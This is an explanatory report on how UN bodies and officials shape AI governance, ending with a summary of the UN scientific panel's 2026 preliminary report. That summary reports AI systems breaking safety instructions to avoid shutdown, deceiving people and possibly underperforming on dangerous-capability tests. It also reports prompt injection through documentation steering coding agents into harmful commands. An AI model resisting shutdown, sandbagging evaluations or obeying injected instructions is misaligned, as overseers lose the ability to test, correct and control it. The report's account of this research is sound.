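# The United Nations and AI governance: can its officials move member states?

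## How the UN decides, and what its officials may do

The United Nations (UN), founded in 1945, has 193 member states. Its main purpose is to keep the peace, but its members also use it to work on health, trade, human rights and, in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI). In 2024 they agreed the Global Digital Compact, a set of promises on digital cooperation. The compact led to two new institutions, a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a recurring meeting open to all governments. In November 2026 the UN and the government of Barbados held a summit in Bridgetown on AI safety, which means preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether people misuse them or lose control of them.

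UN officials, the people employed by the UN or its agencies, prepared much of this. They cannot pass laws, inspect laboratories or fine companies, so anything they achieve on AI safety depends on governments choosing to act. Their chances of success depend on who makes decisions at the UN and what the rules allow its staff to do.

### Who decides what

Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly, so Tuvalu's vote counts as much as China's. Chapter IV of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, allows the Assembly to discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations, which members are not obliged to follow. The Assembly has firm powers only over the UN itself. It approves the budget, divides the bill among the members and can create new bodies. It established the Global Dialogue through resolution 79/325 (United Nations, 2026).

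Most questions in the General Assembly need a simple majority of the members present and voting. The budget and recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds. Abstentions do not count as votes, so a two-thirds majority is 129 if all 193 members vote but only 102 if 40 abstain. A government that dislikes a text on AI but does not want to stop it can therefore abstain. The Assembly also adopts many texts without a vote, when no delegation insists on one.

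Unlike the Assembly, the Security Council can make decisions that all members "agree to accept and carry out" under Chapter V of the United Nations Charter. The Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit permanently, and the Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. A permanent member that does not fully agree with a text can also abstain, and the text still passes if it has nine votes, as the United Nations' *Voting System* page explains. The elected members can also block a text together, since it fails if any seven members withhold their votes.

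The veto does not apply to procedural questions, such as whether to hold a meeting. A single permanent member can therefore block any substantive decision on AI, but not a discussion of it. Most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, comes from laboratories in the United States and China. Both countries have the veto, so the Council, the only UN organ that can bind every member, cannot bind either of them without its consent.

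The Secretariat is the UN's permanent staff, headed by the Secretary-General. It services meetings, writes reports and carries out what the Assembly and the Council ask of it, but it has no vote in either. Member states also set its pay. The International Civil Service Commission (2025), which makes recommendations on UN pay and conduct, reported that in December 2024 the Assembly left staff education grants and child allowances unchanged, against the Commission's advice.

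The specialised agencies are separate organisations with their own members and governing bodies. They include the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture. The Assembly may examine their administrative budgets but can only recommend changes, and the Secretary-General cannot give the agencies orders.

### Articles 97, 99 and 100

Three articles in Chapter XV of the United Nations Charter define the position of the Secretary-General and the staff. Under Article 97, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation. Because the veto applies to the recommendation, each permanent member can block any candidate. The next term runs for five years from January 2027, according to UN News's *Security Council lays the ground in the race for the next Secretary-General* (2025). By early December 2026,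 ten straw polls had produced no agreed successor to António Guterres, according to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*.

A Secretary-General who hopes for a second term has good reason not to quarrel with any of the Security Council's five permanent members. Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, told the Council in June 1950 that it had a clear duty to restore peace in Korea. The Soviet Union blocked his second term, and he stayed only because the General Assembly voted on its own that November to extend his time in office.

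Under Article 99, the Secretary-General may bring before the Security Council any matter that he or she believes may threaten international peace and security. It is the only political power that the Charter gives the office outright. *As Secretary-General candidates are encouraged to act under Article 99* (Sievers and Daws, 2026) traces the article's use since 1950. When a Secretary-General invokes it, the Council's own rules require its president to call a meeting. Explicit invocations are rare. Estimates of the total range from four to more than a hundred, depending on whether they include letters and briefings that never mention the article. The three Secretaries-General who served between 1992 and 2016 never formally invoked it.

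Guterres invoked Article 99 in December 2023, over the war in Gaza. Two days after his letter, the Council met and voted on a ceasefire resolution. Thirteen members voted in favour, the United Kingdom abstained and the United States vetoed it. Sievers and Daws stress this risk, that a Secretary-General uses up political capital by invoking the article and may look ineffectual afterwards. All the cases they list concern wars or other crises in particular countries. The wording of Article 99 would also cover a dangerous technology, but a Secretary-General who invoked it over AI would have no precedent on that list, and a permanent member could still veto any resolution.

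Under Article 100 of the UN Charter, UN officials may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority, including companies and campaign groups, and governments promise not to try to influence them. The article does not keep politics out of appointments. Jeffrey Feltman, an American who became the UN's Under-Secretary-General for Political Affairs in 2012, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that he got the job because Washington insisted on an American. He said that neither the Obama nor the first Trump administration put his oath to the UN at risk afterwards, though other officials may have had a harder time.

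### What an official may do about AI safety

The rules let an official who wants governments to act on AI publish evidence, bring ministers together, suggest wording to negotiators who ask for it, and advise ministries that want advice. The Secretary-General may also appeal to all members at once. Guterres did this in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, when he called on them to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risks, as dpa-AFX reported in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

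UN officials may not act for one government against another, or join a country's political fight over AI. *Guidance on Political Activities* (2025), which FICSA, a federation of UN staff associations, circulated, shows how far these limits reach into private life. Staff may vote, discuss politics privately and make normal donations to a party. They may not stand for office, demonstrate against a government, publicly try to discredit one, or write articles or speak to the press without permission. The guidance also advises them to think carefully before they "like" a political post. An ITU engineer who considers a country's AI law reckless can tell her friends so, but the rules don't allow her to start a public campaign against it.

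These limits affect how officials talk. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, told Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that the Bridgetown summit should make national approaches stronger and more compatible "without imposing a single model". Gill has to remain acceptable to all 193 member states, including those that want no international rules on AI, so his language may sound timid to a campaigner.

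### Officials, ambassadors and experts

News reports often use "the UN" for three groups that answer to different authorities. All three took part in the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026.

UN officials ran the organisation. They came from the Secretary-General's own office, Gill's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the ITU and UNESCO.

Two national ambassadors, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, chaired the meeting. Ambassadors in this role, called co-chairs or co-facilitators, have real influence over how a discussion runs and which compromise members consider, but they are not UN officials. López works for the government of El Salvador, and persuading her alone cannot change that country's vote.

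The scientific panel, whose 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, presented its preliminary report. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Panel members are outside experts who assess evidence but have no vote on what governments do with it. The UN has long had separate rules for people who work for it without joining the Secretariat. One set, the *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002), also covers "experts on mission".

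A person's role depends on whom they answer to at the time, and titles or earlier jobs can mislead. The Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, which meets under a weapons convention, consists of national delegations, not independent scientists. Feltman was an American ambassador before he joined the UN, and Michelle Bachelet was president of Chile before she led the UN's human rights office.

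### From a ministry to a vote

In an invented example, a draft resolution asks governments to tell one another about serious AI incidents, and a country called Arvenia has to decide its position. That process begins in the digital ministry, where a civil servant reads the draft and writes a page of advice. She may be one of very few people in the government who know the subject. Outsiders have their best chance to influence Arvenia's position at this stage, before any minister has taken a view. A researcher, a company or a UN official who has worked with the ministry can supply the facts she relies on.

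The foreign ministry then weighs that advice against its other goals, such as a trade deal with the United States or Chinese investment in a port. Technical evidence counts for less at this stage. An outsider who wants to change the result has to reach the minister, members of parliament or an allied government.

The foreign ministry sends its decision as an instruction to Arvenia's permanent mission, the country's embassy to the UN. Some instructions are detailed. Others say little more than "go along with the regional group", which gives the diplomat at the mission wide discretion and makes them well worth talking to. During the negotiation, the mission proposes changes, reports home and asks for new instructions. UN officials can offer wording, and outside experts can brief the delegates. Once the text is final, the mission sponsors it, votes for or against it, or abstains, as the capital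 has instructed. It is too late to lobby the ambassador on the morning of the vote, unless doing so leads to a call to the capital.

Outsiders can also contribute before any draft exists. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, sent a five-point plan that included an international panel on AI to the High-level Advisory Body on AI. The Secretary-General had appointed this group of experts, which reported in September 2024. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the plan informed the body's recommendations. But they belong to the Center, and the similarity between the plan and the recommendations does not prove that one influenced the other. Competition for attention is also stiff, since governments, companies, civil society groups and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions before the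 Geneva meeting.

### Five degrees of commitment, five means of influence

Governments respond to all this with anything from a speech to a statute. It helps to keep five degrees of commitment apart, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. A government speaks. Arvenia's president tells the General Assembly that powerful AI worries her.
2. It changes its stated position. Arvenia used to reject international talks on testing AI models, and now announces that it would join them.
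3. It votes or sponsors. Arvenia's mission co-sponsors the resolution on AI incidents.
4. It gives money, staff or information. The digital ministry lends two engineers to a UN testing project and hands over its own incident records.
5. It accepts binding duties or changes its law. Arvenia's parliament obliges AI developers to report every serious incident within three days.

Governments need not go through these degrees in order, and some pass laws at home without speaking about the subject at the UN. Some degrees are also further apart than others. A country with no AI developers gives up very little when it votes for testing rules, so a large majority in the General Assembly can vote for them without anyone changing how they build AI.

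UN officials have five means of moving a government up this scale:

- agenda: they get leaders and ministers to take up AI risks at all;
- evidence: they organise assessments that governments with no experts of their own can use;
- texts: they help negotiators find wording that enough countries can accept;
- willing governments: they find a state that will call a meeting or table a proposal;
- technical help: they advise ministries that are writing AI policy.

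### The main UN bodies active on AI

Few of the bodies below can require a government to do anything, and even their most prominent products are usually appeals. The Berliner Zeitung pointed out in *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* that the hosts' closing declaration in Bridgetown is a political call and not an agreement.

| Body | Who belongs to it | What it can do | One dated act |
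|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | All 193 member states | Recommend action to governments, approve the UN budget, create new bodies | 2024: agreed the Global Digital Compact |
| Security Council | 15 member states, five of them with a veto | Take decisions that bind all members | July 2023: held its first meeting on AI |
| Secretary-General | One official, whom the Assembly appoints | Appeal to states, convene meetings, appoint staff and advisers, bring threats before the Council | 23 November 2026: called for talks on a common AI risk framework |
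| Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | UN officials | Organise, advise and report | July 2026: helped to run the first Global Dialogue |
| Scientific panel | 40 outside experts | Assess evidence for member states | 6 July 2026: presented its preliminary report |
| Global Dialogue | All governments, with companies and civil society taking part | Discuss AI governance and share practices | 6–7 July 2026: met for the first time, in Geneva |
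| High-level Advisory Body on AI | Outside experts whom the Secretary-General appointed | Propose new institutions (it has finished its work) | September 2024: published *Governing AI for Humanity* |
| UNESCO | Its own member states and staff | Adopt recommendations, help governments to assess their readiness for AI | 2021: adopted a recommendation on AI ethics, the first widely adopted global standard in the field according to Hickok and colleagues |
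| ITU | Its own member states and staff | Develop technical standards, convene governments and companies | July 2026: served in the Global Dialogue's joint secretariat |
| UN human rights office | UN officials | Investigate, report and recommend | 2021: urged states to ban AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law |
| Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons | Delegations of the states in a weapons convention | Discuss and draft rules, which bind only states that later accept them | Shortly before the Bridgetown summit of November 2026: saw its talks run on to 2028, according to the Berliner Zeitung |

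## How the Secretary-General puts AI on governments' agenda

A minister who has never thought about AI risks will not send a diplomat to negotiate about them. During his ten years as Secretary-General, António Guterres has tried to draw such ministers' attention to the subject through speeches, policy briefs, a technology envoy and a body of experts. His office also lets him raise it with leaders in private. Most of those conversations leave no public record, so their influence is much harder to judge than that of his speeches.

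### Speeches

A speech takes the Secretary-General little effort. His office gives him the platform, his staff draft the text, diplomats report it to their capitals and journalists may quote it. In an early address to the General Assembly, Guterres warned that AI could have a dramatic impact on jobs, global security and "the very fabric of societies", according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, an overview from the UN information centre UNRIC. By 2019 he was also calling for a ban on weapons that kill without human involvement.

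In 2023 his warnings became more urgent. Scientists and AI developers had just compared the risk from AI with that of nuclear war. At a press briefing on 12 June (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*), Guterres said that the world must take their warnings seriously without losing sight of the harm that online lies and hatred were already doing. For him, the central danger was that AI might take away people's control over decisions.

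A reporter then asked whether the UN should use its power to convene governments. Guterres answered that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. He liked the IAEA's solid base of knowledge and its regulatory functions, though these are limited. Reuters reported in *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023) that Guterres was backing a proposal by some AI executives. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had suggested that such a body could restrict the deployment of AI systems, check compliance with safety standards and track the use of computing power. Guterres also told the reporters that only member states, not the Secretariat, could create an agency.

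Member states have not created an inspectorate, and Guterres has moved from that idea to institutions they were willing to have. When he launched the Global Dialogue in September 2025, he described a system that rests on policy, science and capacity (*Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*). Early the next year, he promised that the scientific panel would let all member states take part on an equal footing, whatever their technological capacity (Guterres, 2026). But his tone did not soften. In July 2026, The National reported, he told governments not to wait, because the further AI advanced without shared rules, the less say they would have in the outcome.

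It is hard to attribute any government's interest in AI to Guterres's speeches, because ministers were also encountering ChatGPT, scientists' warnings and AI companies' lobbying in the same months. The proposed AI agency is a useful test of his influence because he clearly supported it in public, with some of the industry behind him, and governments did not act on it.

Governments can also take an interest in AI without focusing on its safety. According to ITU, they were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first in the written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Many ministers who now discuss AI at the UN have come mainly for that help.

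### Policy briefs

A policy brief turns a general appeal into proposals that negotiators can borrow. UN staff collect the research and write the text, and the Secretary-General publishes it in his own name. Guterres called the June 2023 briefing to launch a brief on false information and hate speech online. He asked governments not to spread either, and asked technology companies to give up business models that put users' engagement above their safety. In the brief, he also asked for urgent measures to make all AI applications safe and consistent with human rights.

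Guterres planned to turn the brief into a voluntary code of conduct before the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders in September 2024. The UN would issue the code as its own after consulting governments, companies and civil society, and he did not intend to ask the General Assembly to approve it.

This method appeals to UN officials because no member state can block the text or spend months weakening it. But since no state has accepted the code, a company or ministry that ignores it is not breaking any commitment.

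Outsiders can trace the effect of a brief more easily than the effect of a speech, because they can compare the brief's wording with the texts states later adopt. If the wording matches, it has spread from the brief to the adopted text, but the match doesn't show who put it there or whether UN staff had first borrowed it from a government.

### Private conversations

The Secretary-General can telephone presidents and prime ministers, and he meets many of them in New York each September. A call to the president of Arvenia, an invented country, might lead her to overrule a cautious foreign ministry and tell her UN mission to support a text on AI incidents. Outsiders would see only the vote, so they could not tell whether it resulted from the call, the work of Arvenia's own civil servants, or a neighbour's promise of investment.

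First-hand accounts of the Secretary-General privately persuading governments on AI are scarce. At his June 2023 briefing, Guterres said that OpenAI's chief executive and several other experts had joined a private meeting of his senior managers. He remarked that the people building AI were now the first to ask for regulation, though it was not clear what some of them meant by it. His account shows that an AI company had access to the top of the UN, but not whether the UN then influenced any government.

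Amandeep Singh Gill, his technology envoy, was equally general in an interview with Peltz (2023), *The UN's tech policy chief is optimistic about AI*. He said the UN offered inclusiveness, legitimacy and authority. He argued that governments that have signed UN human rights treaties must protect people from exclusion by an AI system, and that this creates "a kind of compliance pressure". He admitted that agreement among so many countries takes time while the technology moves fast. He did not describe a conversation in which he had changed a government's mind.

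The silence is understandable, because a leader who read about her private doubts in an official's interview would be less frank the next time, and other leaders would notice. But it also prevents outsiders from knowing how often private persuasion works. To establish a single case, a researcher would need to know the government's instructions before and after the conversation, and to find a participant willing to explain the change. Until such accounts appear, private access is a plausible means of influence with almost no public evidence behind it, and its value to someone considering a UN career for that access is unproven.

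### The technology envoy

The Secretary-General has wars and famines to deal with, so he needs someone to work on technology full-time. He appointed Gill in June 2022, with the rank of Under-Secretary-General. Gill knew both the subject and how diplomats bargain. He had been India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament from 2016 to 2018 and had then helped to lead the Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation, according to the World Economic Forum's *Amandeep Singh Gill*.

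TIME's article *Amandeep Singh Gill* describes the envoy's job as coordinating work on digital technology within the UN and among governments, companies and civil society. He needs a small staff, a travel budget and good contacts, and his work produces meetings, consultations and proposals. In *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector*, Gill told Devex, a news organisation that covers international development, that one of his goals for 2026 was to learn from companies how they were applying AI governance.

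Some of this diplomacy happens in public. On 13 February 2024, Gill appeared at the World Governments Summit with Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, and Philip Thigo, an adviser to Kenya's government, according to the World Governments Summit's *H.E. Amandeep Gill*. Al Olama and Thigo also sat on the Secretary-General's advisory body, so they could take its ideas straight to the people who write their countries' positions, without going through a foreign ministry. The public record does not show whether they did so, or with what result.

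Gill's office has grown. It began as the envoy's office and became the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in January 2025. The larger office can organise more meetings on AI safety. Member states had to agree to the change, but it took place inside the UN and does not mean that any government has changed its policy.

### The advisory body

Through expert bodies, a Secretary-General can put forward ideas that no government has to take responsibility for. Guterres first proposed an expert body on AI in 2020, in his *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*. He returned to the idea in June 2023 and convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October that year.

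He chose the members himself from people nominated by member states or through a public call. He appointed 39 people from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominees, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Besides the two government figures from Dubai and Nairobi, they included Mira Murati, then of OpenAI, the Chinese legal scholar Zhang Linghan, and Gill. All served in a personal capacity. States had no vote on who joined or what the body concluded. They kept more control over the later scientific panel, whose members the General Assembly appoints.

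The body's terms of reference called for a high-level analysis by the end of 2023 and a second report by August 2024. They also expressly allowed the body to make detailed proposals for a new international agency. Its interim report of December 2023 set out principles and the functions that international governance might need, but left the choice of institutions for later. Among other things, the body wanted governance to include all countries and to be based on the UN Charter and human rights law.

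The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI then held 18 detailed discussions with more than 500 experts, surveyed about 350 experts on AI risks, received more than 250 written submissions and briefed member states repeatedly. It published *Governing AI for Humanity* on 19 September 2024. The report represents the view of a majority of members, and no member had to endorse every point.

The members' best argument for a UN role was a count of which countries took part in seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, took part in all of them, and 118 took part in none. Those 118 will live with AI systems built elsewhere, and the UN is the one place where they all already have a seat.

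The body did not endorse the agency that had interested Guterres. It found in its consultations that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to inspect and enforce, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. The body's members also doubted the comparison with nuclear technology. Nuclear energy depends on particular materials, which states largely control, and nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide. But AI is spread across companies and governments, and using it as a weapon may be cheap and easy to hide.

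They did not rule out an agency, writing that states might need one if uncontrollable AI systems became a prospect, if people deployed systems that nobody could trace to an owner, or if AI showed signs of "superintelligence". They also warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for the threat to emerge, but they recommended only that experts keep watch. That may seem odd to readers who worry most about losing control of AI.

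### What states did with the seven recommendations

The body made seven recommendations. Most already had a counterpart in the zero draft, the first version of the Global Digital Compact that member states negotiated. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* reproduces that draft, which was circulating by April 2024. The table compares the draft with the body's advice and with what states did up to July 2026. "Weakened" means that states accepted a softer version, and "postponed" means that they asked for more work before deciding.

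| Recommendation, September 2024 | Zero draft, April 2024 | What states did, with document and date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel with a yearly report | Panel with six-monthly reports | Promised it in the compact, 22 September 2024, and created it through resolution 79/325, 26 August 2025 | Adopted |
| 2. Policy dialogue, twice a year | Dialogue, once a year | Promised and created it in the same two documents, as a yearly meeting | Adopted |
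| 3. Exchange for AI standards | Call on standards bodies to cooperate | Kept the call in the compact, 22 September 2024, without creating an exchange | Weakened |
| 4. Network of centres for capacity-building | International partnerships | Encouraged partnerships in a UN text on digital development, December 2025 | Weakened |
| 5. Global fund for AI | Fund with a target of $100 million at launch in 2025 | Asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options in the compact, 22 September 2024 | Postponed |
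| 6. Framework for AI training data | Talks on common data definitions and standards | Sent data governance in general to a working group in the compact, 22 September 2024 | Postponed |
| 7. AI office in the Secretariat | Office for all digital technology | Asked for a proposal in the compact, 22 September 2024; the wider office opened in January 2025 | Adopted |

States adopted three recommendations, weakened two, postponed two and dropped none outright. A stricter count would class the dialogue as weakened rather than adopted, because it meets half as often as the body wanted.

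Three out of seven is a respectable result for a group with no formal power, but the three are the cheapest and least demanding items. The panel assesses evidence, the dialogue lets governments talk, and the office supports the other two. None of them requires a government to do anything about the AI systems its companies build.

The fund would have required money, which belongs to the fourth degree of commitment, and states held back. Guterres kept asking, calling for $3 billion to build AI capacity in developing countries in a speech ahead of the Geneva meeting, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. That was thirty times the target in the zero draft. In Geneva in July 2026, he announced a Global Fund for AI and a network for capacity-building, Hickok and colleagues report. His announcement does not commit any government to pay, so the fund should be judged by how much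 states put into it.

The body wanted the fund to help poorer countries with shared computing, data sets and testing tools. Some of that would make AI safer, but most of it would serve development. A donor government could support the fund generously without restricting any frontier AI company.

### Would states have created the panel and the dialogue anyway?

Several observers credit the advisory body with influencing governments. Hickok and colleagues write that its final report "helped catalyze" the panel and the dialogue. The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the body's recommendations inspired the states that adopted the compact. Neither source explains how this influence worked, and the dates make it doubtful that the final report had much effect.

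The body published that report on 19 September 2024, and member states adopted the compact three days later. They had already spent months on the text, and more than ten of them had objected to versions of it before the summit, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation. The report's publication could not have led them to add two new institutions in three days.

The zero draft of the Global Digital Compact already included both the panel and the dialogue. Global Partners Digital's *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024) is dated 18 April, five months before the final report.

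The interim report is more likely to have influenced the compact, because it came out about four months before the zero draft, early enough for the drafters to use its ideas. Gill was a member of the advisory body, and his office also supported the talks on the compact, so ideas could pass between the two before publication. In the compact, states asked the Secretary-General to take account of the advisory body's recommendations when he drew up his financing options for AI. This is direct evidence that the negotiators knew what the experts wanted, at least on the fund.

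The institutions that states created also have some of the features that the body recommended. The panel issues a report every year, as the body advised, rather than every six months, as the zero draft proposed. The first dialogue took place alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva, and the body had suggested holding it on the margins of existing meetings. But the dialogue meets once a year, as in the zero draft, rather than twice, as the body wanted. These details suggest that the body had some influence on the design, but they are too few to settle the matter, because a diplomat who wanted to save money might have made the same choices without reading the body's report.

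The main ideas also had other sources. In 2018, Canada and France had announced plans for an international panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. Their plan became the Global Partnership on AI, a smaller group outside the UN. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's plan also included a panel. Governments were acting on their own as well. When Guterres announced his plans in June 2023, one member state had already said it would hold an AI summit that year, and he promised not to compete with it. By the spring of 2024, the General Assembly had adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI.

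In his September 2023 interview, before the advisory body existed, Gill hoped for a common understanding of AI's risks and of the tools that might control them. He also spoke of a political decision that governments would have to take at the Summit of the Future a year later. The advisory body therefore seems to have been one part of the plan rather than its origin. A panel of experts from 33 countries could make the proposals credible to governments that might have distrusted them if they had come from the Secretariat, Washington or Beijing alone.

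States also influenced the experts. The body briefed governments throughout its work, and its members wrote that they had considered "what could realistically be achieved within a year". They dropped the idea of an agency partly because states did not want to pay for one. If advisers recommend what governments are already prepared to accept, a high adoption rate does not prove that the advice persuaded anyone.

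Without the advisory body, states would probably still have set up some international dialogue and some scientific assessment of AI. They would have been less likely to do both inside the UN, open to all 193 members, by August 2025. Guterres and Gill had tied the question to a summit with a fixed date and had experts working on it well beforehand. The 2025 resolution still took several months of negotiations in New York, and its terms depended on what each government told its diplomats to accept.

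## The scientific panel: shared evidence as a means of influence

Few governments can examine a frontier AI system for themselves. They would need specialists, computing power and a developer willing to give them access, and most countries lack the specialists. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cited UN research showing that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. The panel added that most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to keep up. It is supposed to make up for this shortage by producing one account of the evidence that all 193 member states can use.

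### How evidence could change a position

The civil servant in Arvenia who writes the first page of advice on a UN text has little time and no laboratory for testing AI systems. If a UN panel has already set out how these systems behave in tests, she and her counterparts in other small countries can all summarise the same findings. Their diplomats can then start from a shared view of whether the danger exists and argue about what to do. Her minister will also find it harder to dismiss the findings as an American company's sales pitch or a rival's propaganda, because Arvenia had a say in appointing the people who wrote them.

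Shared evidence also takes away the excuse of ignorance. When the panel published its report, co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that this was the moment "the world stops being able to say it didn't know", The National reported. António Guterres made the same point at the launch, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. This pressure is weak because a government can accept that a risk is real and still decide that a trade deal matters more.

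To show that the panel had changed Arvenia's position, a researcher would need to know what the country said before and after a report, and have some evidence that the report caused the change. An official's account of what changed the minister's mind would help. So would a speech that cites the panel, though a citation proves little on its own because governments like to quote experts who already agree with them. Comparing countries would provide better evidence. If the panel works by supplying missing expertise, it should change the positions of governments without AI specialists more than those of governments with many.

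### Mandate and members

Under Resolution 79/325, the panel assesses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It does no experiments of its own. It must present one summary report a year to member states at the Global Dialogue, and it may publish thematic briefs in between. The resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI, so its members left out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse.

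Governments disagreed about how closely they should be involved in the experts' work. Developing countries wanted a channel through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and more say over nominations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Countries of the Global North fiercely opposed any such channel. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a compromise in which a council of governments would review the annual report, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. Ultimately, the panel's members had full discretion over the contents of their first report. States mainly influence the panel earlier, when they appoint its members.

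That process began with candidates from 140 countries, according to Shein (2026), in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. Guterres drew up a shortlist, and in February 2026 the General Assembly appointed 40 people for three years. They come from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States and one from each of the others, including Russia, Iran and Israel. Legally, members serve in a personal capacity as UN experts on mission, not as representatives of their countries, and each has promised not to take instructions from any government.

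The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and is co-president of LawZero, an AI safety organisation. Ressa co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler and received the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize for her journalism. The panel's *Panel Members* describes the other members as coming from a wide range of backgrounds, including companies, universities and civil society.

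UN officials support the panel but do not sit on it. Amandeep Singh Gill coordinates its secretariat, and his staff raise money and organise meetings. Three people from the United Nations University helped to draft and edit the first report, answering to the panel on its content. Rapporteurs came from the ITU, UNESCO, the UN human rights office and other parts of the system. An official in one of these jobs can make a finding clearer, or get it to a ministry in time for a negotiation, but cannot decide what the finding is.

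### What counts as agreement

Ressa said that the panel required a broad scientific consensus before it included a finding. The preliminary report describes its contents as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. It doesn't give the number of members who supported each finding, so a reader cannot tell whether a sentence had the support of 39 members or 25.

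A loose rule prevents any one member from blocking a finding. If the panel needed unanimity, a government that disliked a sentence about AI systems deceiving their users would need only one sympathetic expert on the panel to remove it. But the rule also hides disagreement, although the panel's mandate includes documenting where scientists disagree. A ministry deciding whether to fund AI testing would like to know which findings nearly divided the panel.

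### The preliminary report

The panel worked fast, first meeting in March 2026 and publishing its report on 1 July. In that time it held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. UN staff sent the report to every member state before the Geneva dialogue the following week.

The panel's members wrote that reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous AI systems "are lacking". There is no scientific guarantee that an AI agent, a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision, will follow its instructions, and cases of agents violating them are accumulating. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel expects the risk of losing control to grow significantly as people give these systems more freedom to act.

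Deceptive behaviour makes this harder to study. The panel defines deception as an AI system systematically misleading people or other agents about its knowledge, plans or capabilities, and says that researchers are seeing it more often. Some models also appear to recognise when they are being tested. A model that can do both might perform badly on purpose in a test for dangerous abilities, and its developers would then release it believing it was harmless. The panel concluded that safety tests remain vulnerable to manipulation by the systems being tested.

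The report's figures on agents suggest that governments have little time to act. The panel cited one study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. On RE-Bench, a set of tasks in AI research engineering, agents beat human researchers at tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often at tasks of eight hours. The panel called these results a lower bound because AI systems had improved since the tests. It also said that AI "reportedly" now writes 75% of new code at AI developers. Some forecasters expect this to speed up further progress.

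Misuse gets the most detailed treatment, especially in cybersecurity. In a test called CyberGym, agents have to reproduce known security flaws in real software. The best models succeeded in 83.1% of cases in 2026, up from 22.6% a year earlier. Coding agents are also easy targets. When attackers hid instructions in the documentation or code that popular agents consult, up to 84% of attempts got an agent to carry out a harmful command. Models' cybersecurity skills also help defenders. Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after they began using advanced models to look for them.

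The panel was more cautious about biological weapons. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous biological agents, but the members wrote that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

According to the panel, companies largely design the safety tests for their own products, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. A company that keeps its model on its own servers has the best chance of preventing misuse, but the panel rated current safeguards insufficient even in that case. Once a company lets people download a model, it can do almost nothing to stop them from retraining it for malicious purposes. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

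The panel gives no probabilities for its main warnings and does not grade its confidence, so readers have to judge how sure it is from the wording. It states flatly that control methods are lacking, but says only that the gap between capabilities and safeguards "may lead to catastrophic outcomes." The members list subjects on which they could not draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs, biological misuse and the effectiveness of governance instruments. Loss of control is not on that list, though the list only gives examples.

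Some of the panel's claims are stronger than the references given for them. The panel cites a 2015 paper, published seven years before ChatGPT, for its statement that methods of control remain underdeveloped. The statement may well be true, but the reference would not convince a sceptical finance ministry adviser who checked it.

Such an adviser may never get that far. The website of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offered the executive summary of the panel's *Preliminary Report* in all six official UN languages, but the full report only in English and French. Many of the governments that need the report most therefore have only the three-page summary to work from.

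### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

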